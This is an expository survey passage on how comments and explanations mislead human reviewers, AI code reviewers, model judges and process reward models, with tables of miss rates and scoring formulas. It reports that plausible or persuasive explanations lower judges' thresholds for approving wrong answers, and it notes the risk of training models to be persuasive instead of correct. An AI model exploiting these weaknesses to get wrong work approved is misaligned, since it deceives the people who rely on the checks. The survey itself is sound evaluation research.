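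A comment that leaves out a condition could easily hide the error in the first example. For example, the comment might read, "If the function reports a close pair, two numbers in the list are closer together than the threshold." This omits the only faulty part of the assertion, the requirement that the two numbers differ, so a programmer who compared the comment with the function's description would find nothing wrong.

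The evidence that inaccurate comments mislead people is fairly weak. Only one of the three kinds of inaccurate comment clearly reduced accuracy, and the researchers did not adjust that result for the number of comparisons they made. The functions were also short, and the comments came from older GPT models. The experiment better supports the more modest conclusion that adding a comment does not make people much better at catching errors.

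Comments can also affect whether programmers use code. Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, gave 173 programmers AI-written JavaScript solutions with or without comments. They measured adoption by how closely each programmer's final code resembled the AI's solution. The comments significantly affected adoption, regardless of expertise. But adopting more code is only a mistake if the code is wrong, so this result does not show that the comments misled anyone.

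### Explanations from an AI reviewer

Developers also use language models to review code that other people or models have written, where the explanation supports a recommendation to accept or reject a change. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people nine real changes to Python programs, each with a recommendation from GPT-4o. Each participant saw three changes at each level of explanation.

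| What participants saw | Average trust, out of 5 | Agreement with the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.41 | 66.7% |
| Recommendation and a list of reasons | 3.77 | 89.2% |
| The same, with further explanations attached to lines of code | 3.99 | 77.5% |

Trust was highest with the fullest explanations, but agreement was highest with the list of reasons alone. Gao and colleagues suggest that detailed explanations give people more to object to. One participant found the model's argument plausible but went against its recommendation because the two seemed contradictory. Only participants given the fullest explanations expressed disagreement with the model's reasoning or uncertainty about it. This explanation of the results is tentative because the two conditions with reasons did not differ significantly in trust or agreement after the researchers corrected for multiple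 comparisons.

The study could not test whether explanations help people catch bad advice, because every recommendation matched the project's decision. By that standard, participants who agreed more often were also right more often, so a persuasive explanation would have had the same effect as an informative one. A bug in the software that assigned the tasks also paired some changes more often with one level of explanation than with another, so the changes themselves may account for part of the difference.

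### Complexity, trust in the author and workload

Reviewers may accept incorrect code for reasons unrelated to its explanation. The clearest evidence is an experiment by Singh and colleagues, described in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed code revision. The experimenters varied how complex the code was and whether they labeled the revision as written by a person or an AI. Developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex, but the label had no statistically supported effect.

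In the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, the incorrect assertions were slightly more complex than the correct ones on one measure, but this difference did not explain the gap in accuracy.

Other experiments have found that labels do affect how people review code. Rahman and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Huang and colleagues, in which 37 students were slightly less likely to accept pull requests labeled as a machine's work. That study concerned an automated repair tool rather than a language model. In *Developer Behaviors in Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) told half of 28 participants that a language model had written the code they were checking. According to Rahman and colleagues, these participants put more effort into some kinds of checking and performed better. The experiment with 385 developers is much larger, but it tested a single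 decision to accept or reject, so a label could still affect how people find and repair errors.

In surveys, developers report being more cautious about AI-written code than about code written by people. Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners how they review pull requests from people and from AI systems, and 64.9 percent rated their initial trust lower for the AI's. The share who would block a change if they still had doubts was 19.4 percent for human work and 43.9 percent for AI work.

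*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for revisions that had already passed automated tests. Respondents rated how willing they would be to accept each revision without further explanation. For every type of change, more respondents rated the AI's revision below a person's than above it. The difference was largest for refactors, which reorganise code without changing what it does: 146 respondents rated the AI's revision lower and 21 rated it higher. But the question about AI always came second, which may have encouraged respondents to rate the two differently. What people say about their caution is also weaker evidence than the errors they catch.

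Rahman and colleagues report that in an early experiment by Perry and colleagues (2023), participants who had an AI assistant for security-related programming tasks wrote less secure code than those without one but were more confident that it was secure. The 47 participants were writing code rather than reviewing someone else's. The extra confidence of those with the assistant could have come from its explanations, the look of its code or simply having help, and the comparison can't separate these.

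Workload is harder to assess because none of these experiments varied how much code people had to review. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, examined records from GitHub, a website where developers store and review code. In mid-2025, more than half of the accepted pull requests by coding agents, which are AI systems that edit and run code, had no human review. By early 2026, this share had fallen towards the roughly 14 percent rate for human pull requests. An explanation can't have persuaded a reviewer who never looked at the change, so the number of faulty changes that get into a program is by itself a poor measure of how misleading their descriptions are.

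Some reviews were also less independent than they looked. For 40.1 percent of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had asked the agent for it, compared with 21.5 percent for human pull requests. Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' work received more independent review than people's work if they counted that developer as a reviewer, and less if they counted the developer as the author.

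### Models as reviewers

Many teams now have a second model review each change before they accept it. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models on 90 patches (small code changes) that coding agents had written for the web framework Django. Each patch was supposed to fix a reported problem and had passed the tests of a standard benchmark. The researchers classified 55 of the patches as wrong, mostly because they failed a stricter set of tests.

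The models could read the whole program, run it and write their own tests, but they had no access to the stricter tests. They reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before it answers.

| Model | Miss rate at low, medium and high effort | Correct patches rejected, out of 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67%, 47%, 45% | 2, 2, 2 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65%, 60%, 49% | 2, 3, 3 |
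| Haiku 5.5 | 78%, 64%, 51% | 2, 7, 4 |

Even at high effort, each model accepted nearly half or more of the wrong patches. The models saw no messages from the agents that had written the patches, so the wrong code was plausible enough for them to accept without a persuasive description. The experiment therefore gives a baseline for measuring the effect of descriptions, and the researchers plan to add a note from the patch's author in a later study.

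More effort did help. In 18 of its 90 low-effort reviews, Opus gave a verdict without reasoning first, and it accepted all 18 patches, 6 of which were wrong. At high effort, it always reasoned first. The researchers estimate that about 17 percent of Django patches that pass the ordinary tests are wrong. At that rate, acceptance by Opus at high effort raises the chance that a patch is correct from 83 to 91 percent.

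The miss rates depend on which patches count as wrong. The stricter tests came from the official fixes, and some may check for behavior that was not requested in the issues. A model that judged the 55 wrong patches one by one classified 32 as failing a test of something not required by their issue. Without those 32, Opus at high effort still accepted 8 of the remaining 23 (35 percent), but 23 patches are too few to confirm that more effort helps. The researchers also changed 11 of the 90 gold labels after collecting the reviews. With the original labels, the miss rate for Opus at high effort is 55 percent instead of 45.

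The results also call for caution because all the patches came from one program, and Opus had probably seen many of the official fixes in training, since it could reproduce most of their changed lines from the issue alone. Two of the three researchers are connected with Trust My Bot, a tool that uses this kind of automated review, and one of them develops it. They disclose this, and the high miss rates do not obviously favour their product. They also disclose that Claude Opus 5.5, one of the models they tested, computed the statistics and drafted the paper.

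Shen and colleagues also had models examine the reasons behind each verdict, though no person checked this analysis. Of 205 rejections of wrong patches, 146 clearly identified the defect in their feedback, but so did 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch. The reviewing model may have accepted those 111 patches because it judged that the issue did not require the missing behaviour. A developer who saw only the verdict would not know about that judgment and so could not disagree with it.

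## How explanations mislead automated judges

The Claude models that reviewed the Django patches received only the code. Many automated judges also receive the explanation accompanying an answer, which can change their verdict.

A model judge is a language model that grades another model's output. Its prompt contains the question, the answer and grading instructions, such as to reply "correct" or "incorrect" or to give a score from 0 to 7. Some prompts also include a reference answer. Without one, the judge can rely only on what it learned in training and on the submitted answer, including any explanation. It generates its verdict the same way it generates any other text, so an explanation in the prompt can make "correct" a more probable reply even if the answer is wrong.

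Developers use model judges because human experts are slow and expensive. They use the verdicts to rank competing models, and can also use them in place of human ratings as the reward in training. A judge that approves persuasive wrong answers can therefore put the wrong model at the top of a ranking, or train a model to be persuasive.

### The same answers with and without an explanation

In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models that can process images and text as judges of answers from GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-5.4 mini had answered 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to cause mistakes, and got 96 wrong. Each judge received the image, the question and the answer, and chose one of four labels from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct".

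The researchers then showed the judges the same answers with three kinds of explanation: plain justifications written after the answer, the chain of thought that GPT-5.4 mini had produced along with the answer, and explanations that each used one of 41 persuasion techniques. The table gives averages for the 14 judges.

| What came with the answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
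|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.6% | 76.7% |
| Plain justification | 70.3% | 87.4% |
| Chain of thought | 71.4% | 88.3% |
| Persuasive argument | 70.1% | 87.4% |

The miss rate was high even without an explanation, because the questions were hard. The judges themselves answered only 52 percent of them correctly. Explanations raised the miss rate by 12 to 14 percentage points.

Overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 58.3 percent to between 56.4 and 56.7 percent, because the judges accepted more right answers as well as more wrong ones. A developer who checked only overall accuracy would probably not notice the problem.

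The effect on rankings could be large. At these average rates, judges would approve 79 percent of the answers from a model that was right half the time and justified every answer, but only 77 percent of those from a model that was always right and gave no explanations.

### A lower bar for acceptance

A judge might accept more answers because it has become worse at telling right from wrong, or because it now needs less evidence to say "correct". Signal detection theory, which engineers first worked out for radar and psychologists later adopted to study perception and decisions, separates the two:

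discrimination = z(share of wrong answers rejected) − z(share of right answers rejected)

threshold = ½ × [z(share of wrong answers rejected) + z(share of right answers rejected)]

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. A judge with a lower threshold accepts answers more readily.

With no explanation, the average judge rejected 42.4 percent of wrong answers and 23.3 percent of right ones, for a discrimination of about 0.5 and a threshold of −0.46. With a plain justification, it rejected 29.7 percent of wrong answers and 12.6 percent of right ones. Discrimination barely changed, at about 0.6, but the threshold dropped to −0.84. Cai and colleagues also did the calculation judge by judge and found a similar drop in the threshold and no clear change in average discrimination.

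Two controls suggest that the judges respond to the content of an explanation. Generic text with no details about the question made them slightly more likely to reject an answer. A chain of thought from a different question made them much more likely to reject it, even when the answer was right. To persuade a judge, an explanation seems to need specific reasons for the answer being judged.

An automated judge accepted 36 to 39 percent of the wrong answers it had previously called "definitely incorrect" when they came with a plausible explanation. It accepted 10 percent when they came with generic text, which gives a rough idea of how often verdicts change for other reasons.

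Explanations with more persuasive rhetoric were, on average, no more effective than those with less. Threats worked about as well as dense information.

When wrong answers came with explanations, the eight open models used as judges, which had 2 to 32 billion parameters, rejected them about 20 percentage points less often. Four of the six commercial models showed smaller drops. The other two rejected wrong answers more often with explanations, Gemini 3.1 Pro by 2 to 6 points and GPT-5.6 Luna by 6 to 11. However, explanations did mislead Luna on a separate set of questions about locating objects in images.

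### When stronger judges read the reasoning

Tu and colleagues ran a similar comparison with text. Their judges assessed answers to 500 short factual questions, with and without the reasoning behind them. A judge had to reply "certain" if it was sure that an answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise, so it may have rejected some answers only because it was unsure.

The paper reports mistaken approvals as a share of all answers. The miss rates in the table are that share divided by the share of answers that were wrong. Each arrow goes from the miss rate when the judge was given only the answer to the rate when it was also given the reasoning.

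| Judge | Wrong answers by Qwen3-8B | Wrong answers by DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 23% → 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77% → 92% | 34% → 98% |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 17% → 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 18% → 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 12% → 63% |

The two small judges in the top rows accepted far more wrong answers after reading the reasoning, whichever model wrote it. The three stronger judges resisted the reasoning of Qwen3-8B, a small model, and two of them rejected many more wrong answers after reading it. But DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning misled all five judges. Tu and colleagues suspect that its reasoning looks plausible and well structured even when the answer is wrong.

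The stronger judges did well with Qwen3-8B's reasoning, but they also rejected more right answers when they saw it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 9 percent of the right answers when it saw them alone and 44 percent when it saw the reasoning. Its overall accuracy rose from 75.8 to 84.0 percent, but 77 percent of the answers were wrong, so almost any judge would have become more accurate by rejecting more of them. Its discrimination, or ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, fell from about 1.9 to 1.6 by the signal detection formula. DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o show the same pattern. The reasoning made two of these judges much stricter, but these figures don't show that it improved discrimination in any of them.

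On easy questions, a judge's accuracy can rise even as it misses more wrong answers. On a set of school mathematics problems, reading the reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy as a judge from 75.2 to 94.6 percent, but the share of wrong answers it approved also rose, from 40 to 87 percent. Because 94 percent of the answers were right, a judge that approved everything would have been almost as accurate.

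In another experiment, the researchers inserted four true but irrelevant statements at the start of each chain, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. GPT-4o's approval rate fell from 48.6 to 18.4 percent. Since 44.8 percent of the answers in that set were right, it must have rejected most of the right ones. The same statements at the end of the chain lowered its approval rate only to 39.2 percent. GPT-4o probably relies in part on how well the text flows, since it reacted so strongly to an interruption.

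These judges all date from 2025 or earlier and gave their verdicts without reasoning first. Newer judges that work through a question may do better. But in one version of the experiment with images, the judges reasoned before their verdict, and explanations still raised their ratings of wrong answers.

### Grading proofs

A developer can hide the explanation from a judge that only has to check a short answer. This doesn't work for a proof, because the judge has to assess the argument itself.

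*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared seven model judges with human experts on 272 university mathematics problems. Five models wrote proofs, and 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading them from 0 to 1. A score of at least 0.9 counted as a pass, which allows for minor faults in the writing. The experts passed 67.7 percent of the proofs.

GPT-5.2 Pro passed the fewest of the proofs that the experts had failed, but it still passed 38.0 percent of them. Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8 percent. DeepSeek-V3's overall pass rate of 72.2 percent was the closest to the experts', but only because its mistakes partly cancelled out. It passed 39.6 percent of the flawed proofs and failed 12.3 percent of the sound ones.

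The judges' errors also depended on the field. In combinatorics, where a proof may have to construct a new object or match two sets exactly, Llama 4 Maverick's scores were on average 0.36 higher than the experts'. In complex analysis, Grok 4's scores were on average 0.15 lower than the experts'. Gonzalez and colleagues think that the experts in complex analysis allowed proofs to leave out routine steps, while the models marked them down for it.

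Some of the false steps were easy to overlook. In a problem about graphs of any size, models assumed the graph was finite so that their induction would end. In a problem about plane graphs, which can be drawn without crossing lines, they assumed the one-to-one correspondence they had to verify and ignored the requirement that the graph be connected. The experts routinely took off 0.5 to 0.75 points for assuming finiteness or using advanced theorems to skip the main derivation. According to Gonzalez and colleagues, the model judges often gave partial credit for persuasive structure instead.

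Formatting may also have affected the scores. Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick tended to give higher scores to proofs with denser mathematical typesetting, although the correlations were weak (about 0.17 and 0.16). GPT-5.2 Pro did not show this tendency.

### Errors planted in olympiad solutions

The errors in the university study arose naturally, so the researchers could not control where they occurred. For *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) instead took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and added faults that should lower the score by a known number of points out of 7. Two experts graded each of the 48 flawed solutions.

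One problem is to prove that if n is a large enough odd number, then every digit of nᵏ in base 2n is greater than a given number d. For example, if n is 5, k is 2 and d is 1, then nᵏ is 25, base 2n is base 10, and both digits are greater than d. The correct solution proves the claim for the last k digits and shows that there are no others, since nᵏ is less than (2n)ᵏ.

A flawed version leaves out only that remark. Every remaining line is correct, but the solution no longer shows that it has covered all the digits, so it loses a point. A judge that checks each line in turn will find nothing wrong. To catch the flaw, it has to notice that a necessary statement is missing.

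The researchers measured agreement with the experts' grades using quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. It penalises large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Agreement between the two experts was 0.76. No model reached 0.70, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and the best score without them was 0.53.

The reference solution and marking scheme helped most judges, but GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B agreed with the experts more when they had neither. Ospanov and colleagues found that small models often failed to follow the reference solution and invented content instead.

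Even with this material, three of the four models in a closer comparison gave scores that were too high on average. Kimi K2.5's were 2.2 points too high, Qwen3.5-27B's 1.7 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview's 1.4, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash's were 0.7 too low. The sample is small and covers six problems, so these figures are only a rough guide to how the models would grade other solutions.

### Models that judge their own explanations

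Automated systems often have a model check its own work before anyone else reads it. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested whether ten models agreed with themselves. In one test, they asked a model to write a correct answer with a deliberately flawed explanation, then asked the same model to judge that explanation.

The models averaged 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4o scored 1.00, while GPT-5, a later and generally stronger model, scored −0.05. The average rose to 0.79 when both the answer and the explanation had to be wrong. This suggests that a right answer makes a bad explanation harder to reject, although the number of cases per model was small.

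A disagreement can have several causes. The model may have missed a flaw it had planted, or it may have failed to plant one. A capable model might also repair the argument as it reads and judge the repaired version. The test can't separate these causes, because it compares a model only with itself and nobody labeled the explanations independently.

A model's agreement with itself doesn't guarantee quality either, because it can apply the same misunderstanding when it writes an answer and when it checks it. Mancoridis and Hitzig also examined medical cases with mistakes that doctors had confirmed. The models that agreed with themselves more often tended to repeat more of these mistakes.

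### Why judges accept the argument

A judge may miss the same errors as the model that wrote the answers. GPT-5.4 mini, which wrote the answers in the experiment with images, rejected only 17.7 percent of its own wrong answers when it saw them without explanations, the lowest rate among the 14 judges. Adding a plain justification lowered this rate by just 4 points, since it was already so low.

Shared blind spots explain much less about the other judges. They saw the same wrong answers in both conditions, so a false belief about the answer should have affected both verdicts. Explanations by Gemini 3 Flash, from a different developer, also reduced the rejection of wrong answers almost as much as GPT-5.4 mini's did. In the university proofs, Gonzalez and colleagues found almost no favouritism between models of the same family after allowing for proof quality and the judges' strictness.

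Persuasive arguments can mislead judges even on questions the judges can answer. Cai and colleagues tested this with 70 easy questions, which the judges answered correctly 93 percent of the time. The judges rejected 84 percent of deliberately wrong answers to these questions when the answers came alone, and 77 percent when they came with persuasive arguments. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered all 70 questions correctly, but its rejection rate still fell by 6 points.

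The judges' lack of knowledge is therefore not the whole cause, but it probably makes the problem worse. The average drop was 7 points on the easy questions and 12.5 points on the main set. However, the wrong answers on the easy questions were deliberate and may have been more obvious than natural mistakes, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the judges' knowledge.

The remaining hypothesis is that judges tend to agree with relevant, coherent text. This fits the lower threshold for approving both right and wrong answers, the failure of generic explanations, and the effect of irrelevant facts on GPT-4o. It also fits the results for DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning. GPT-4o declined to approve 83 percent of that model's wrong answers when it saw them alone, but approved 87 percent of them when it also saw the reasoning.

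Judges can sensibly give weight to explanations if good explanations usually come with right answers, but the judges in these experiments gave similar weight to explanations for wrong answers. When Cai and colleagues also drew a red box around the object an answer named, judges accepted even more wrong answers, although the box showed only where the wrong object was.

### What better instructions can recover

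Cai and colleagues tried five changes to the judges' prompts on ten of the models. The most effective was telling the judge to decide conservatively, which raised the rejection of wrong answers by 25 percent in relative terms, compared with the same persuasive explanations and no extra instruction. The next best, making the judge answer the question itself before judging, raised it by 13 percent. Starting from about 30 percent, these gains would bring the rejection rate to roughly 37 and 34 percent, still below the 42 percent rate when the judges saw no explanation.

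The effect of the conservative instruction also depended on the model. It raised Gemma 3-12B's rejection rate by 22.7 points, which put it above its rate without explanations, but lowered InternVL3.5-8B's by 1 point. Developers therefore need to test an instruction on the judge they intend to use.

More detailed grading rules had little effect on how a model graded proofs. Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 Pro a stricter set of rules that penalised the use of advanced theorems without derivation. Its scores had a correlation of 0.67 with the experts' scores under the stricter rules and 0.69 under the ordinary ones. The experts had used only the ordinary rules, so a judge that applied the stricter ones should have agreed with the experts less. The small difference suggests that the judge hardly changed its grading.

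Warning a judge about deceptive solutions does not reliably make it stricter. Ospanov and colleagues compared three grading prompts, one of which includes a warning to be careful with solutions that "pretend" to be correct. With that prompt, three of the four models graded more generously than with a plainer one, and the fourth, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, graded more strictly. The prompts also differ in other ways, including how they define partial credit, so the warning may not have caused these changes.

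Asking the same judge repeatedly also left most of its bias in place. When Kimi K2.5 graded each solution 16 times and the most common grade was used, it still gave 2.2 points too many. Repetition reduces random variation, but an argument that misleads a judge once will usually mislead it again.

A more promising method makes the judge argue against its first impression. Ospanov and colleagues had a model write a justification for every grade from 0 to 7, and then had the same model rate how fair each justification was. Their program repeatedly chose a justification to rate according to

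average rating so far + c × √(2 ln t ÷ N)

Here t is the current round number, N is how many times the program has tried that grade, and c sets how much it explores. The second term favours grades with few ratings, so a plausible grade gets another chance after one poor rating. Kimi K2.5's average error fell from 2.2 points too many to 0.2, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview's fell from 1.4 to 0.3. Qwen3.5-27B went from too generous to about 1 point too strict.

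Individual grades remained unreliable, with a typical error of about 2 points or more. The selection rule seems to matter less than the competing arguments. With Qwen3.5-27B, rating every justification five times gave almost the same agreement with the experts (0.56, compared with 0.57), though it took more ratings. The method also needs a reference solution and a marking scheme, which nobody has for a proof of a new theorem.

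## Finding the first wrong step with process reward models

Process reward models score each step of a solution, so they can indicate where it goes wrong. In the standard test of this ability, a model receives a question and a solution divided into steps 1 to T. It must return the number of the first wrong step, or "none" if all the steps are sound.

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes a problem that asks for a whole number n from 0 to 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. A model recalled that cosine repeats every 360° and correctly reduced cos 568° to cos 208°. In its third step, it correctly observed that cosine is symmetric about 180°, but wrongly concluded that cos θ = cos(180° − θ). The symmetry means that cos θ = cos(360° − θ), so n is 152. The false formula gives cos(−28°), which the model correctly rewrote as cos 28° in the next step. The first wrong step, and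 so the answer to the test question, is step 3.

Zheng and colleagues count a step as wrong if it contains a miscalculation, an invalid deduction or a misunderstood concept, or if it omits a condition or justification the solution needs.

### Why a prefix stays wrong

The step that turned cos(−28°) into cos 28° applied a true rule to a wrong value, so annotators could reasonably disagree about whether it is correct. Researchers avoid this problem by labeling prefixes instead of single steps. A prefix is the part of a chain from the beginning up to a given step.

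Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, set yₜ to 1 if steps 1 to t contain an error and to 0 if they don't. A longer prefix includes everything in a shorter one, so an error can't disappear:

yₜ₊₁ ≥ yₜ

The first four labels for the cosine solution are 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the first 1 marks the first erroneous step.

A typical process reward model is a language model with a small added component that estimates, after each step, the probability that the step is correct. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) uses these estimates to calculate the probability that each step contains the first error. Suppose a model gives three steps probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. The chance that the first error is in step 3 is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50 percent. It is 10 percent for step 1 and 18 percent for step 2, and there is a 22 percent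 chance that the solution has no error. Other developers pick the first step with a score below a fixed threshold.

The rule that a prefix stays wrong fits poorly with reasoning models, which sometimes go back and correct themselves. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, therefore track whether a chain contains an *unresolved* error. Their model estimates two probabilities for each step: that it breaks valid reasoning (a) and that it repairs invalid reasoning (b). If v is the probability that the reasoning was valid before the step, then afterwards it is

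v(1 − a) + (1 − v)b

Suppose v is 0.95 and a model writes 25 + 144 = 159, a step with a = 0.8 and b = 0. The probability falls to 0.19. If the next step corrects the sum to 169, with a = 0.05 and b = 0.9, the probability rises to 0.91. This second kind of score is the one needed for deciding whether to trust the conclusion. Finding every false statement requires the first kind.

### Labels from people

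Process reward models learn from reasoning chains with labeled steps. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues distinguished feedback on the reasoning process from feedback on the outcome. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues released PRM800K, a large set of mathematical solutions in which people marked steps as good, neutral or bad. The annotators stopped at the first error, as Gan and colleagues point out, so the data contain little about how a chain might recover.

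Human labels are expensive and sometimes wrong. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (Pisano and Navigli, 2026) reports that Lightman and colleagues kept annotators who agreed with a set of reference labels more than 75 percent of the time. Pisano and Navigli infer that up to a quarter of the labels could be wrong, though this is a worst case.

Zheng and colleagues found that locating the first error is hard. Their annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics but hesitated so often on competition problems that the researchers gave them the reference solutions. The researchers kept a chain only if three annotators, out of at most five, agreed on where the first error was. They discarded about 30 percent of the chains, mostly for lack of agreement. Among the flawed chains they kept from the hardest set of problems, the first three annotators had all agreed only 48 percent of the time.

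### Labels from continuations

A cheaper method replaces the annotator with repeated sampling. A program cuts a solution off after a given step, has a language model finish it several times, and counts how often the final answer is right. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, describe this Monte Carlo label as

label = continuations that reach the right answer ÷ all continuations

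Math-Shepherd, a widely used training set, has labels of this kind. These labels measure how useful a prefix is to the model that continues it, which can differ from whether the prefix is sound. Each invented case below assumes eight continuations. The first two cases use a problem that asks for the perimeter of a right triangle with shorter sides of 5 and 12 cm.

| Prefix | Sound? | Right answers out of 8 | Label |
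|---|---|---|---|
| 25 + 144 = 169 | Yes | 8 | 1.00 |
| 25 + 144 = 159 | No | 6, because the model often notices the slip | 0.75 |
| Strike out the sixes in 16/64 | No | 8, because 1/4 happens to be right | 1.00 |
| A correct first step on a very hard problem | Yes | 0, because the model can't do the rest | 0.00 |

A developer who treated every label above one half as "correct" would mislabel three of these four prefixes. Sampling more continuations would not correct the labels for the slip or the struck-out sixes, because the model does reach the right answer from those prefixes. It would help with some hard problems. If a model succeeds from a sound prefix 10 percent of the time, there is a 43 percent chance (0.9⁸) that all eight continuations will fail.

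On hard problems, language models often reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. Zheng and colleagues' annotators examined solutions with right answers and found an error in 3.5 percent of those for grade-school problems and 51.8 percent of those for the hardest olympiad-level problems. They counted missing justifications as errors, as well as false statements.

### Training without step labels

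Several newer methods need neither annotators nor continuations. Lee and colleagues score a step by how much it raises a model's log-probability of the right answer, minus the average rise for a few wrong answers. If a step doubles the probability of the right answer and halves that of each wrong one, its score is log 2 − log ½, or about 1.39. This took 84 percent less time than sampling eight continuations. But the score still measures progress towards the answer, so an invalid step that gives the right answer, such as striking out the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4, could score highly.

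Jia and colleagues use only the final answer. They assume that a chain with a wrong answer has at least one bad prefix and that a chain with a right answer has none. The model gives each prefix t a probability pₜ of containing an error, and the method combines these into one prediction for the whole chain:

prediction = Σ wₜpₜ, where wₜ is proportional to e^(pₜ/α)

A small α makes the prediction close to the highest pₜ, and a large α makes it close to the average. For probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the average is 0.37, and α = 1 gives a prediction of 0.52. Training compares the prediction with the actual outcome and adjusts the probabilities.

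The weighted sum forces every prefix to contribute. Using the highest probability alone seems more natural, since one error is enough to spoil a chain, but when the researchers tried this, the model learned to judge only the last prefix, which contains the entire solution, and gave meaningless scores to the others.

The researchers acknowledge that the assumption about right answers is the weak point. In one experiment, they marked whole chains as right or wrong according to PRM800K's human step labels instead of the final answers, and the method then did almost as well as training on the step labels. Much of the usual gap between the two may therefore come from chains that reach the right answer by bad reasoning.

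Gadetsky and colleagues train a process reward model without step labels or answers. They insert a plus or minus sign after each step of a solution and calculate the probability that a language model assigns to each sign. For every possible location of the first error, they add up the log probabilities of the matching signs. They score many solutions together, so that each serves as an example for the next, and train the process reward model to favour the locations with the highest scores. Because the training signal comes entirely from a language model, an error that looks correct to that model will probably get a plus sign.

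Other researchers generate chains that a program can label exactly. Pisano and Navigli turned about 15,000 planning puzzles, such as the Tower of Hanoi, into nearly a million labeled steps. An impossible move scores 0, a move that makes the goal unreachable scores 0.25, and an optimal move scores 1. Adding these steps to the usual training data improved results in mathematics and in other areas.

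Exact labels from another subject are much less useful on their own. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that training a model on 20,000 artificial logic chains raised its average ProcessBench score from 4.1 to 19.2 out of 100, which is still lower than most models trained on mathematics.

### ProcessBench scores by difficulty

ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions by twelve open models to problems from four sources. In order of difficulty, these are GSM8K (grade-school problems), MATH (competition problems), OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (both olympiad-level). The score, called F1, is the harmonic mean of two accuracies:

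F1 = 2ab ÷ (a + b)

Here a is the share of flawed solutions for which the model correctly identifies the first wrong step, and b is the share of sound solutions for which it answers "none". If a is 0.6 and b is 0.9, F1 is 1.08 ÷ 1.5, or 0.72, while the ordinary average is 0.75. The difference is larger for one-sided models, such as one that always answers "none", which has an average of 0.5 but an F1 of 0.

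The F1 scores in the table are percentages. They come from Jia and colleagues, Gadetsky and colleagues, and Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *GPRM*.

| Model | Source of step labels | GSM8K | MATH | Olympiad-Bench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, with a prompt | None | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |
| GPRM-14B | A stronger model, then PRM800K | 74.7 | 79.3 | 73.9 | 75.3 | 75.8 |
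| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | People (PRM800K) | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | The model's own probabilities | 58.3 | 52.6 | 42.7 | 39.8 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Final answers | 65.7 | 48.7 | 26.2 | 19.9 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Continuations | 59.2 | 31.1 | 12.7 | 8.1 | 27.8 |

The three versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B show how much the labels matter. With labels from continuations, the model did nearly as well on grade-school problems as with human labels, but it failed almost completely on the hardest ones. One would expect this if continuations mislabel more steps on harder problems. The comparison between continuations and final answers is the fairest, since both versions learned from the same solutions. PRM800K contains different solutions, which may account for part of its advantage.

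In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, the highest score went to o1-mini, a general reasoning model from 2024 not trained specifically for this task. It identified the first wrong step in only 75 percent of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions. The comparison includes no frontier models from 2026, which may well do better.

A model can score low because it flags the wrong step, even when it detects that a solution is flawed. In an analysis by Zhang and colleagues, a scorer given only the current and earlier steps found the first error in 49.2 percent of cases, flagged the wrong step in 37.6 percent and missed the error in 13.2 percent. When the scorer was also given the later steps, it flagged the wrong step in 15.7 percent of cases. The researchers attribute this difference largely to exploratory steps that look like mistakes until a later step uses them.

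The scores probably overstate how well models find the first wrong step, because Zheng and colleagues discarded the 30 percent of solutions where experts couldn't agree on that step. Models would probably find those solutions hard too.

### What PRMBench adds

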